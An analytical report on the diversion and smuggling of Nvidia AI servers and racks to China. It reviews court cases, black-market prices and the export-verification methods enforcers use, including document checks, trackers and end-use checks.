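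In one transaction described in the indictment, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them from California to Malaysia. According to the indictment, one of his co-conspirators later told an official there that the buyer was based in China. The servers cost about $281,000 each, a plausible price for an eight-GPU server of the H100 generation. If the rest cost the same, $300 million would have bought a little over 1,000 servers. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, even though such companies do not usually need hundreds of AI servers.

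The Keelung case involved newer hardware, the most powerful in any of these cases. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city indicted a group of managers and dealers over 130 servers with B300 accelerators. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. According to the prosecutors, 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan.

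At eight accelerators per server, 74 servers hold 592 B300s, about as many accelerators as eight rack-scale cabinets. Their combined TPP is about 35.5 million, roughly three times the level at which the November 2026 rule treats a data centre's computing power as significant. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026) reports that prosecutors estimate the illicit profit on these machines at more than $21.2 million. That is about $286,000 per server, more than half the ordinary market price of a B200 server, so the trade could remain profitable even with considerable extra freight and handling costs.

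Several of the Keelung defendants had worked for the companies that were supposed to prevent such sales. Prosecutors say staff must visit the customer's premises before a sale of more than eight high-end servers. They call an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang (no connection with the Supermicro defendant is alleged) the "key figure" who authorised the release of the hardware. Other defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan or created false websites to make customers look genuine. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations, and Supermicro said its own cooperation led to the arrests of two of its former employees. Prosecutors want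 the maximum of five years in prison for four of the defendants, but these are still allegations.

No hardware moved in the Thailand case. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* concerns Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip, from a California company for about $170 million in the name of a Thai firm. He certified that none of the servers was destined for China and paid over $20 million in January 2024.

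The sale then failed during compliance checks. When English asked the seller to include Zheng and Kelly in emails about its compliance review, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai firm was on the list. It told him this was "odd". The chip's manufacturer then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. English allegedly tried again in April 2024, with an order for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, which also failed. Prosecutors filed complaints against all three men in March 2026, more than two years after the seller raised its doubts, and the charges were still allegations at that date.

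The servers in the first order cost about $227,000 each on average, so these too were probably eight-GPU machines or similar. Staff at two companies asked who would use the machines and did not accept the answers. The machines' size and weight did not affect the outcome. In the Supermicro and Keelung cases, by contrast, people inside the companies allegedly helped to supply such answers.

### The Megaspeed investigation

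Singapore has treated the same trade as fraud against the seller. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about the end users of machines worth about $390 million, which the government said had gone on to Malaysia. Those were also allegations. That month it also began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates AI data centres, over possible false declarations in server purchases.

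*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that US officials identified "suspicious activity" at Megaspeed in 2024 and were concerned that chips might have gone to restricted destinations. The officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Officials then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang, before the Justice Department took over the investigation.

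The matter became a public scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that US intelligence officials suspected her of being a Chinese operative. NPR had not verified the claim, and China's embassy rejects it. The relationship does not show where any hardware went, but the criminal investigation of Megaspeed concerns diverted hardware and has now produced a charge.

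On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). He allegedly did so on Megaspeed's behalf (AP, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Megaspeed has long denied any part in illegal transfers.

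Megaspeed's defence relies on inspections. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all visited its sites over six months and that there was no evidence of any violation. Nvidia said in November 2026 that investigators had "debunked" the claims of diversion the year before. These statements may prove right, but after the Supermicro case, a successful inspection is weaker evidence than it once seemed unless the inspectors tested whether the machines worked.

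### The cases side by side

Accelerator counts marked "about" are estimates, based on prices or on counting eight accelerators per server. Each case is listed with its latest known status and the date of that status.

| Case | Physical unit | Amount | What reached China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's luggage (2023) | Loose accelerators | 6 | All 6 | Press report |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Loose H100s and H200s | At least $160 million (about 4,000–6,400 accelerators) | An unknown part; authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash | Hsu and his company: guilty pleas, October 2025. Yuan and Gong: allegation, December 2025 |
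| Florida | Loose A100s and H200s; HPE machines with H100s | 450 loose accelerators and 10 machines | 400 A100s | Allegation, November 2025 |
| Supermicro | Servers | $2.5 billion bought | At least $510 million in a few weeks (about 8,000 accelerators or more) | Sun: guilty plea, October 2026. Liaw and Chang: allegation |
| Thailand | Servers | 750 ordered for $170 million, then 500 more | None | Allegation, March 2026 |
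| Keelung | B300 servers | 130 | 74 (about 592 accelerators) | Allegation, August 2026 |
| EarthMade | Servers | Over $300 million (about 1,000 servers) | All of it, according to prosecutors | Allegation, October 2026 |
| Shao and Megaspeed | Servers with Nvidia chips | – | – | Allegation, December 2026 |

By value, most of the trade in these cases was in complete servers, probably because a server arrives ready to use and a dealer can order hundreds on one invoice.

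The number of chips taken can be a poor measure of the computing power taken. The 592 accelerators in the Keelung servers have about 18 times the combined TPP of the 400 A100s in the Florida case, because a B300 has 12 times the TPP of an A100. As each generation packs more computing power into a server, smugglers need fewer servers to move the same amount, and enforcers who intercept half the servers may still miss most of the computing power.

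### Theft from an owner

The suppliers in these cases sold the hardware and were paid for it, even where their own employees allegedly deceived them. None of the defendants is accused of stealing a server, and nobody had to break into a data centre, because a willing buyer could take delivery of the hardware directly.

Two older cases show that thieves take computing hardware, although neither involved controlled accelerators. In October 2021, someone stole a shipment of graphics cards from a truck travelling from San Francisco to a warehouse in Southern California. The cards belonged to EVGA, an American company that sold them to gamers. EVGA soon announced the theft, refused to register the stolen cards or honour their warranties, and let buyers check serial numbers on its website. People who buy from smugglers rarely face such obstacles, because the original seller does not know that anything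 is wrong.

The other case comes from Iceland, where burglars took about 600 bitcoin-mining computers, worth some $2 million, from data centres in December 2017 and January 2018. Like AI servers, these machines are of little use unless run at high power, so the Icelandic police watched for unusual electricity consumption, hoping the thieves would switch them on. A court convicted the leader and several accomplices in January 2019. The burglaries show that locking a data centre may not prevent theft when a few people can lift each machine.

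For enforcing compute controls, theft differs from smuggling mainly in how soon the authorities can learn of it. An owner who has the serial numbers can tell the police and the manufacturer which machines are missing on the day of the loss. In the Supermicro case, the diversion that prosecutors describe took place in April and May 2025, and the buyer was still presenting replicas as the missing servers in August. A duty to report lost or stolen accelerators would produce reports from honest burglary victims but not from complicit buyers.

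### How much goes undetected

Adding up the cases gives a minimum for the total hardware taken. The Gatekeeper, Florida, Keelung and EarthMade cases, plus only the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case, come to a little over 20,000 accelerators. The total could be nearly 90,000 if all $2.5 billion of purchases in the Supermicro case went to China at the lower server prices of the EarthMade case. Both totals are somewhat high because the Gatekeeper figure includes some hardware that the authorities stopped.

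Estimates of the total number of chips smuggled are much higher. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, which would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The cases above would then account for roughly 5 to 20 per cent of the total.

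Nobody has counted these chips, and the wide CNAS range reflects how uncertain the estimates are. Researchers at CNAS and the research group Epoch AI start from the more than ten schemes that indictments and journalists have revealed, and use statistical models to estimate how much smuggling remained hidden. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, compares the trade to an iceberg in his interview with Tavenner and points out how much depends on the hidden part. If half of all smuggling goes undetected, the true total is twice the known amount. If 90 per cent does, it is ten times as large. Both assumptions are compatible with the same court records. The 5 to 20 per cent above cannot confirm the estimates, because the models start from many of the same cases.

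The known cases are also a biased sample, because American prosecutors mostly find schemes in which a US company sold or assembled the hardware, or the hardware passed through a US warehouse. Feldgoise notes that most AI chips sold abroad are not made in the United States, which makes it harder for American investigators to detect their diversion or intervene. American investigators may never learn of a server that a Taiwanese firm builds and a Malaysian dealer resells. The Keelung case is the exception in this list, and it depended on Taiwanese prosecutors.

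Large orders are also over-represented, because they generate bank transfers, compliance reviews and long email threads that six accelerators in a student's luggage would not. Failed schemes are probably over-represented as well, since a suspicious seller or a detained shipment gives investigators a place to start. These biases do not all point in the same direction, so simply scaling the figures up would not correct for them.

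The delay before charges matters most when judging what form of hardware was taken. Prosecutors in the Thailand case acted 29 months after the first order, and the EarthMade charges of 2026 concern sales in 2023 and 2024. Rack-scale systems reached customers in volume only in 2025. No charge described here mentions a rack-scale system, but several of these schemes ended before many such systems were available to divert.

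## Judging whether a rack is harder to divert than a server

In June 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, complained that people talk about AI chips as if someone could smuggle them in a briefcase. He told an Amazon conference in Washington that the real hardware comes in server racks that are "eight feet tall and weigh two tons". He called it "very easy" to verify that the racks were where they should be (Alper 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). Jensen Huang had made a similar point a month earlier, saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and that nobody would put one in a backpack.

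Sacks wanted the United States to sell more AI hardware abroad, and the administration had just abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped such sales. If the hardware is hard to move and easy to find, a government can allow more exports at the same risk.

Checking has turned out to be harder than Huang suggested. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after visits to its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang had the impression Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The size of a rack is not much help if a supplier cannot get the customer to open it for inspection.

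Sacks was roughly right about how hard it is to move one product, the NVL72, although it weighs somewhat less than two tons. But Nvidia also sells the same generation of chips in much lighter servers and cards.

### What smugglers took instead

Smugglers seem to agree with Sacks that racks are awkward. In December 2025 the news site The Information, citing six unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* summarises the alleged scheme. Shell companies bought servers for data centres in Southeast Asia, contractors for Nvidia's partners inspected the finished sites, and smugglers then dismantled the data centres and sent the servers to China. The sources said smugglers and their customers preferred eight-GPU servers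 to the GB200 NVL72 rack because the servers were smaller and easier to transport covertly.

Nvidia replied that it had received no evidence of or tips about such "phantom datacenters" and that the smuggling "seems far-fetched". The sources are anonymous, and the detail that the servers crossed the border in suitcases is hard to believe because each one weighs 140 kilograms. The general idea has become more plausible, since prosecutors in the Supermicro case also allege an attempt to mislead inspectors about servers that had gone to China.

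Nvidia's position has also changed. A Tom's Hardware headline, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, quotes the company calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". At the December 2026 hearing, Huang said he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied. His word "computers" could mean servers, racks or both.

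The preference for servers supports Sacks on the narrow point that a rack is less convenient. But that inconvenience does not protect Blackwell chips in general, because people who wanted them could get them in smaller servers, and were doing so at the time of his speech. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that Chinese distributors had begun selling B200 accelerators in May. The paper called the units "racks", but they were eight-GPU servers that each weighed about 150 kilograms and were, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*, "about the size of a large suitcase".

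Sellers advertised these machines on social media for about $489,000 each, and some offered to test them for the buyer. The *Financial Times* estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, a figure that Reuters could not independently verify. At the asking price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 B200 servers with 16,000 accelerators, roughly the number in 227 NVL72 racks. The shipments also included older H100s and H200s, so this is only an indication of scale.

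The paper also found sellers offering GB200 racks, but it did not verify that any of them had one. For more than a year, such offers were the main public evidence that anyone had smuggled a rack-scale system.

### The rack in Shanghai

Better evidence appeared in November 2026, when Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to the founder of Megaspeed. One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72, the B300-generation version of the rack, as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). According to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026), the reporters identified the machine by looking up the serial number from the loan documents in a public warranty database, which showed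 that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it.

Three days later Gigabyte said it had traced the serial number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai (AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026)). According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), the company described the rack as a sample shipped under licence. Gigabyte believes it later sent the same customer further small shipments.

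This evidence comes from press reports and a manufacturer's statement, not a criminal charge. A loan document does not prove that a machine works, or even that it is in the building, and a borrower has a reason to make its collateral look good. Someone could also have copied the serial number from a rack elsewhere. But an invented number is unlikely to have matched a real GB300 rack that had gone to Southeast Asia. Most likely, at least one rack-scale system reached China, probably within about a year of leaving the factory.

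The loan seems large, given that an NVL72 costs a few million dollars outside China. Shuoyao may have pledged other assets, or the bank may have valued the rack at Chinese prices. In June 2026, an eight-GPU B300 server cost more than 8 million yuan on the Chinese black market. Nine of these servers, which together have as many GPUs as the rack, would have cost more than 72 million yuan, and prices later rose sharply.

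The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 H200 servers at the same site, along with what it called a GB200 server. With eight accelerators each, the H200 servers have a combined TPP of about 4.1 million, while the single GB300 rack has about 4.3 million. One rack is weak evidence of a regular trade, but even a few racks would provide a significant amount of computing power.

### Weight per accelerator

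The two-ton figure sounds decisive because it compares a whole cabinet with a chip. Dividing by the number of accelerators gives a fairer comparison.

| Machine | Weight | Accelerators | Weight per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 server on sale in China | about 150 kg | 8 | 18.8 kg |
| Nvidia DGX B200 | about 140 kg | 8 | 17.5 kg |
| GB200 NVL72 | about 1,400 kg | 72 | 19.4 kg |
| A rack at Sacks's two US tons | 1,814 kg | 72 | 25.2 kg |

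The rack weighs about 4 per cent more per accelerator than the servers on sale in China. Nine of those servers hold the same 72 accelerators and weigh 1,350 kilograms in total. Most of the weight in both is metal, power supplies, boards and cooling equipment rather than chips. Any difference in how hard they are to divert therefore depends only on the size of the smallest working unit.

A rack's weight does more to stop a burglar than a dishonest owner. A burglar has to get the machine out of a building without the owner's help, and 1,400 kilograms is a serious obstacle. The thieves who carried off 600 bitcoin-mining computers in Iceland could not have done the same with racks, and nobody can take a rack home in their luggage. But in the large smuggling cases, the alleged diverters were the buyers, who had taken delivery and could hire a freight company. A rack weighs about as much as a family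 car, and every lawful customer's rack also travels by freight.

Racks give an enforcer fewer items to track. Ten thousand accelerators arrive in 1,250 servers or in 139 racks. Few companies can afford a rack or have somewhere to run it. But each missing rack represents as much computing power as nine missing servers. A count of racks is also not an exact count of accelerators, because trays are removed for maintenance.

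### What a buyer gives up with the smaller form

A buyer who settles for servers gets almost the same chips, but NVLink joins eight of them, compared with 72 in a rack. Data going to any other accelerator crosses an ordinary, slower data-centre network.

This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek's and many of the other largest models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. An operator can spread the experts over many accelerators, so that each chip stores fewer experts and can process larger batches of tokens for each one. But every accelerator then has to exchange data with many others for every token. NVLink can handle that traffic, but a slower network often can't.

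The research firm SemiAnalysis found in *NVL72* that a GB200 rack running DeepSeek R1 produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per accelerator as a B200 server. The rack could spread the model's experts over as many as 32 accelerators, while the server was limited to eight. For Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, peak output rose by a factor of 3.1, from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second per accelerator.

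At those ratios, matching one rack on this kind of work would take 225 to 317 B200s in servers. Those 28 to 40 servers would weigh roughly 4 to 5.5 tonnes in total, more than the rack.

But these are the best cases for the rack. The ratio of 4.4 applies when each user receives 125 tokens per second, and it can be quite different at other speeds. SemiAnalysis warns that the rack's advantage "is not automatic", because a rack costs more per accelerator. When agents generate the traffic, the software that coordinates the work can become the bottleneck before the connections do. If the model's experts are not spread widely across GPUs, racks sometimes produce less output than eight-GPU servers for the same total cost.

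The chip's generation can matter as much as whether it is in a rack or a server. SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced up to 2.83 times as much output as a GB200 rack, partly because each accelerator has 50 per cent more memory. A B300 in an eight-GPU server has the same extra memory, so someone who buys a smuggled B300 server may recover some of the performance lost by not having a rack.

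All of these tests concern running a finished model. Training spreads work over accelerators differently, and engineers can do more to hide the delays. DeepSeek trained V3 on eight-GPU servers, even with the H800's slower links. Keeping every rack out of China would make the largest models more expensive to serve there, perhaps by a factor of three or four in the worst cases, but it would not prevent anyone from training them.

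### Support and repair

Nvidia's main argument against worrying about diversion is that stolen or smuggled systems work poorly without its help. In 2025 it told Reuters that building data centres from smuggled products was technically and financially inefficient because it serviced only authorised products. In 2026 it told Reuters that as systems become larger and more complex, unlawful diversion is "a recipe for failure". Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* quotes another statement in which the company called data centres built from smuggled products a "dead-end".

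Nvidia wants governments to think that diversion is self-defeating, since the alternative is tighter controls on its sales, but the argument has some merit. Accelerators run hot and fail fairly often, and an owner without a warranty cannot send them back. A rack has many more interdependent parts than a server. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that the cables inside the compute trays have been a major point of failure in assembling the GB200 and GB300 systems. The owner of a single unauthorised rack would have no engineer to call and probably few spare parts.

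China has a repair trade for smaller hardware. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent shops that salvage valuable components from the dead boards of banned GPUs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips and that one of them, in Shenzhen, repaired up to 500 a month. Some of those chips presumably entered China lawfully before the controls, so the number of repairs does not measure smuggling, but the repairs do show that owners can keep accelerators running without Nvidia. None of these accounts describes a repair to a rack-scale system, where Nvidia's argument is most convincing.

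Buyers who knew the risk have still paid $1 million or more for a server with no warranty, so they evidently expect it to run long enough to be worth the money.

The warranty system may be more useful to enforcers as a source of information. A public warranty database linked the Shanghai rack to Gigabyte, and Gigabyte's sales records then linked it to a customer in Malaysia. Both steps depended on the serial number. An eight-GPU server also has a serial number, but a rack's covers nine times as many accelerators.

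### What black-market prices show

At the end of 2025, a server did not cost much more in China than in the United States, which suggests that bulk did not make hardware difficult to smuggle. Anonymous industry sources told Reuters that an eight-GPU B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the Chinese price was only about 14 per cent higher, and that margin had to cover freight, middlemen and the risk of getting caught. The *Financial Times* had estimated a premium of about 50 per cent for B200 servers in mid-2025, though it assumed a lower American price than most other sources.

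Chinese prices then rose steeply. By November 2026, as Nvidia limited how much computing power its overseas partners could rent to Chinese customers, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a price of $2.8 million for a B300 "rack". The "rack" was almost certainly an eight-GPU server, because a real B300 rack costs more than that even when sold legally. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

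| Date | Price in China of an eight-GPU B300 server |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan |
| Spring 2026 | about 7 million yuan |
| June 2026 | more than 8 million yuan |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million (roughly 19 million yuan) |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million (roughly 23 million yuan) |

The B300 server's size and weight stayed the same throughout, so this is not evidence that its form made it harder to move. Reuters' sources attributed the shortage to tighter American enforcement, particularly the charges against a Supermicro co-founder in March. Taiwan and Malaysia also opened investigations. Demand rose as Chinese companies needed more hardware to generate tokens, and China's customs authorities stopped shipments of H200s that the US government had approved. Nobody has separated the effect of enforcement from the effects of the other factors, but all of them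 would have raised prices regardless of the server's form.

Two other products rose proportionally more in price than the B300 server. Between late 2025 and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the price of an A100 server went from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that fits in a bag, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. If bulk were the bottleneck, you would expect the card to have stayed fairly cheap.

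Isolating the effect of form would require the black-market prices of a rack and of nine equivalent servers on the same day. If the rack were much cheaper per accelerator despite its better performance, that would mean buyers saw it as more trouble than the servers. No one has published such a pair of prices, and the loan in Shanghai is a poor substitute.

At the late-November price of $3.4 million each, nine servers would sell for about $31 million, roughly ten times what a GB200 rack with the same number of accelerators costs outside China. A difference that large would justify a great deal of inconvenience in diverting racks, so the preference for servers that The Information's sources described in 2025 may not last.

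### Whether small forms are disappearing

Sacks's claim would become more accurate if Nvidia sold its best chips only as complete racks. Chu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most Blackwell accelerators already went into rack-scale systems. But Nvidia is offering the next generation, Rubin, in an eight-GPU server as well as in a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

The new server holds far more computing power than its predecessors. Rubin performs 35,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 140,000. The following table is based on the assumption that Rubin runs at the same speed in a server as in a rack.

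| Machine | Accelerators | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 server | 8 | 40,000 |
| H100 server | 8 | 127,000 |
| B200 server | 8 | 288,000 |
| B300 server | 8 | 480,000 |
| Rubin server | 8 | 1,120,000 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 4,320,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 10,080,000 |

Eleven Rubin servers would take a data centre over the threshold in the November 2026 rule, compared with about 42 B200 servers. Rubin's speed advantage is smaller for some kinds of work. Chu and colleagues point out that it is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 with 4-bit numbers but only about 1.6 times as fast with 16-bit ones.

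The Vera Rubin rack is easier to assemble than the Blackwell one. The modules in its compute trays plug directly into one another, without cables. Huang said in January 2026 that this cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. The change is meant for factories, and it removes a common cause of faults. It probably also makes the rack easier to maintain without Nvidia's support, which weakens the argument that complexity will stop smugglers.

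In March 2025 Nvidia announced a larger rack for 2027, with 144 packages of four dies each and a power draw of about 600 kilowatts. It would be much harder to house than today's racks, and a small company would be unlikely to buy one. Nvidia's range would still include the smallest servers.

Other companies are also building larger units, but for some of them the business model matters more than the hardware's physical form. Google had rack-scale systems before Nvidia did, and it connects thousands of its TPU accelerators into "pods" that fill many cabinets. It has kept most of them in its own data centres and rented out access, so the customer never receives hardware to divert. Much the same is true of Amazon's Trainium 3 systems. AMD, by contrast, sells accelerators to others, and its Helios rack raises the same questions as Nvidia's. Cerebras, an American company, makes a dinner-plate-sized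 processor from an entire silicon wafer and sells it in a machine that fills roughly a third of a cabinet. That machine is the smallest unit a customer can buy, but it is still much smaller than an NVL72.

Workstation cards, which engineers and film studios buy for ordinary computers, are at the other end of the range. Based on its published speed, the RTX 6000 Pro has a TPP of roughly 8,000, about half that of an H100 but still well above the control threshold. It lacks NVLink, so it is a poor choice for training a large model, but it can run smaller ones. Nvidia has good reason to keep selling these cards as long as people use workstations, and they will get faster as chips improve.

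The small forms are therefore losing market share but not disappearing. Companies that need only eight accelerators, or that have no building that can house a 130-kilowatt cabinet, will keep buying servers. A government that wanted only racks to go to a risky destination would have to make that a condition of the licence, because the market won't bring it about.

### The machines already in use

Such a condition would not affect hardware that is already installed. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper-generation accelerators, which include the H100 and H200. Nvidia sold most of them in eight-GPU servers or as cards, and they will remain useful for years. Chinese buyers began paying three times the previous year's price for the A100 when it was about six years old.

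Owners who replace servers with racks will want to sell the old machines, often to dealers who know less about the final user than the original supplier did. The November 2026 rule has led some owners to do this sooner. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the rule came out. Two people familiar with the offers said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Rental prices in Asia dipped as server prices in China peaked.

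The rule has thus made some chips less valuable where they are lawfully installed, while buyers in China are paying several times the normal price for the same model. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. That limits new supply, but owners can still resell the machines already there.

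## Following shipments and inspecting installed equipment

A licence names a destination, but an accelerator may pass through a freight forwarder, a distributor, a reseller and several warehouses on the way there. It can also leave years later if its owner sells it. Enforcers therefore have to follow the shipment, confirm that it has arrived, and check later that the equipment is still there.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe five methods for these tasks that need no new function in the chip. They rate a method's effectiveness as high if state-linked buyers, shell companies and professional brokers would all find it difficult to evade. A medium rating means that a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and a low rating means that a moderately resourced one could do so alone. They based the ratings on judgement, not tests. The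 last column below is based on how the machines are built.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Hardware it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Low | Not invasive | Any, with fewest items to trace for racks |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Any, if the inspector can open it |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Racks and installed servers |
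| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Servers and rack trays that staff can open |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Cards and removable modules |

### Checking the documents

An exporter or its forwarder must file a shipment's details electronically before it leaves the United States, and BIS and customs can both read the filing. In a document check, BIS, the exporter's compliance staff or an outside auditor could compare the filing with the licence, purchase order, invoice and the buyer's end-use statement to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations agree. They would then check the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse's log. Software could do much of this work.

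The rating is low because people can easily forge documents or hide behind a chain of companies. A few big distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply a large and scattered network of resellers, and each resale adds another set of records. Once a foreign company owns the chips, American officials may need help from that company's government to see its records. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the most practical use of document checks is to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. In most of the large smuggling cases, the seller's invoice named a buyer who was allowed to have the machines, so this check would have found nothing wrong.

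The method works on any form of hardware, but larger units are easier to follow. A thousand accelerators can travel as 1,000 cards, 125 eight-GPU servers or 14 rack-scale systems. Carriers also record weight and dimensions. The false description in Operation Gatekeeper, "generic computer parts", would be harder to believe for a cabinet that is taller than a person and weighs 1.4 tonnes.

Inspectors canntell from a rack's serial number alone whether a tray has since gone missing. An exporter who sells racks would also have to list the serial numbers of the trays and accelerators, which brings back most of the paperwork that tracking whole racks seemed to save.

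### Trackers in transit

US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI hardware, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Nation Thailand. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. Five others in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Supermicro. American investigators have used such devices for decades to follow other controlled goods, including aircraft parts.

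In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers carried large trackers on the boxes, some about the size of a smartphone, and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Resellers evidently knew to look for them, because one source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Dell said it was not aware of any government programme to track shipments, and Nvidia said it did not put secret tracking devices in its products. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, notes that it remains unclear who installs the devices, and where and when.

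A tracker attached to a box no longer shows where the contents are once somebody unpacks them. In the Supermicro case, where a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers, a tracker on the original packaging would have stayed behind, making it look as if the servers had too. Honest buyers also unpack their machines and throw the boxes away, so a tracker that stops at a warehouse or rubbish tip doesn't show that anything illegal has happened.

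A tracker inside the machine is better evidence, and one tracker can cover more chips in a larger unit. A tracker in an eight-GPU server follows eight accelerators, and one in the frame of a rack follows 72. Neither can follow accelerators that someone removes, for example by taking a compute tray out of the rack. Small trackers depend on batteries, so they are more useful for a journey of weeks than for the years a data centre may keep its hardware. Investigators also have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it.

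### Confirming arrival

BIS conducts end-use checks to confirm that goods have reached the right user. It examines the buyer before shipment in a pre-licence check and looks for the goods afterwards in a post-shipment verification. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a specialist picks a suspicious transaction from shipping and licensing records, and an officer, usually from a US embassy or consulate, visits the user. The officer recommends a rating of "favorable" if the user is complying, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check.

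The audit covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, not checks on AI chips, but the process was the same. Of 676 checks, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS argues that the last two groups, almost a fifth of the total, show that the checks worked. The auditors were more concerned about the records. They examined 157 checks in detail and found that 111 had no shipping documents or other supporting evidence in the agency's main system. For seven, the specialists could not find any documents, including the officer's report of the visit. The next official who considers a company's licence application may therefore not know that it failed an inspection. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 had not led to an entry on the agency's internal watch list, although its guidelines required one.

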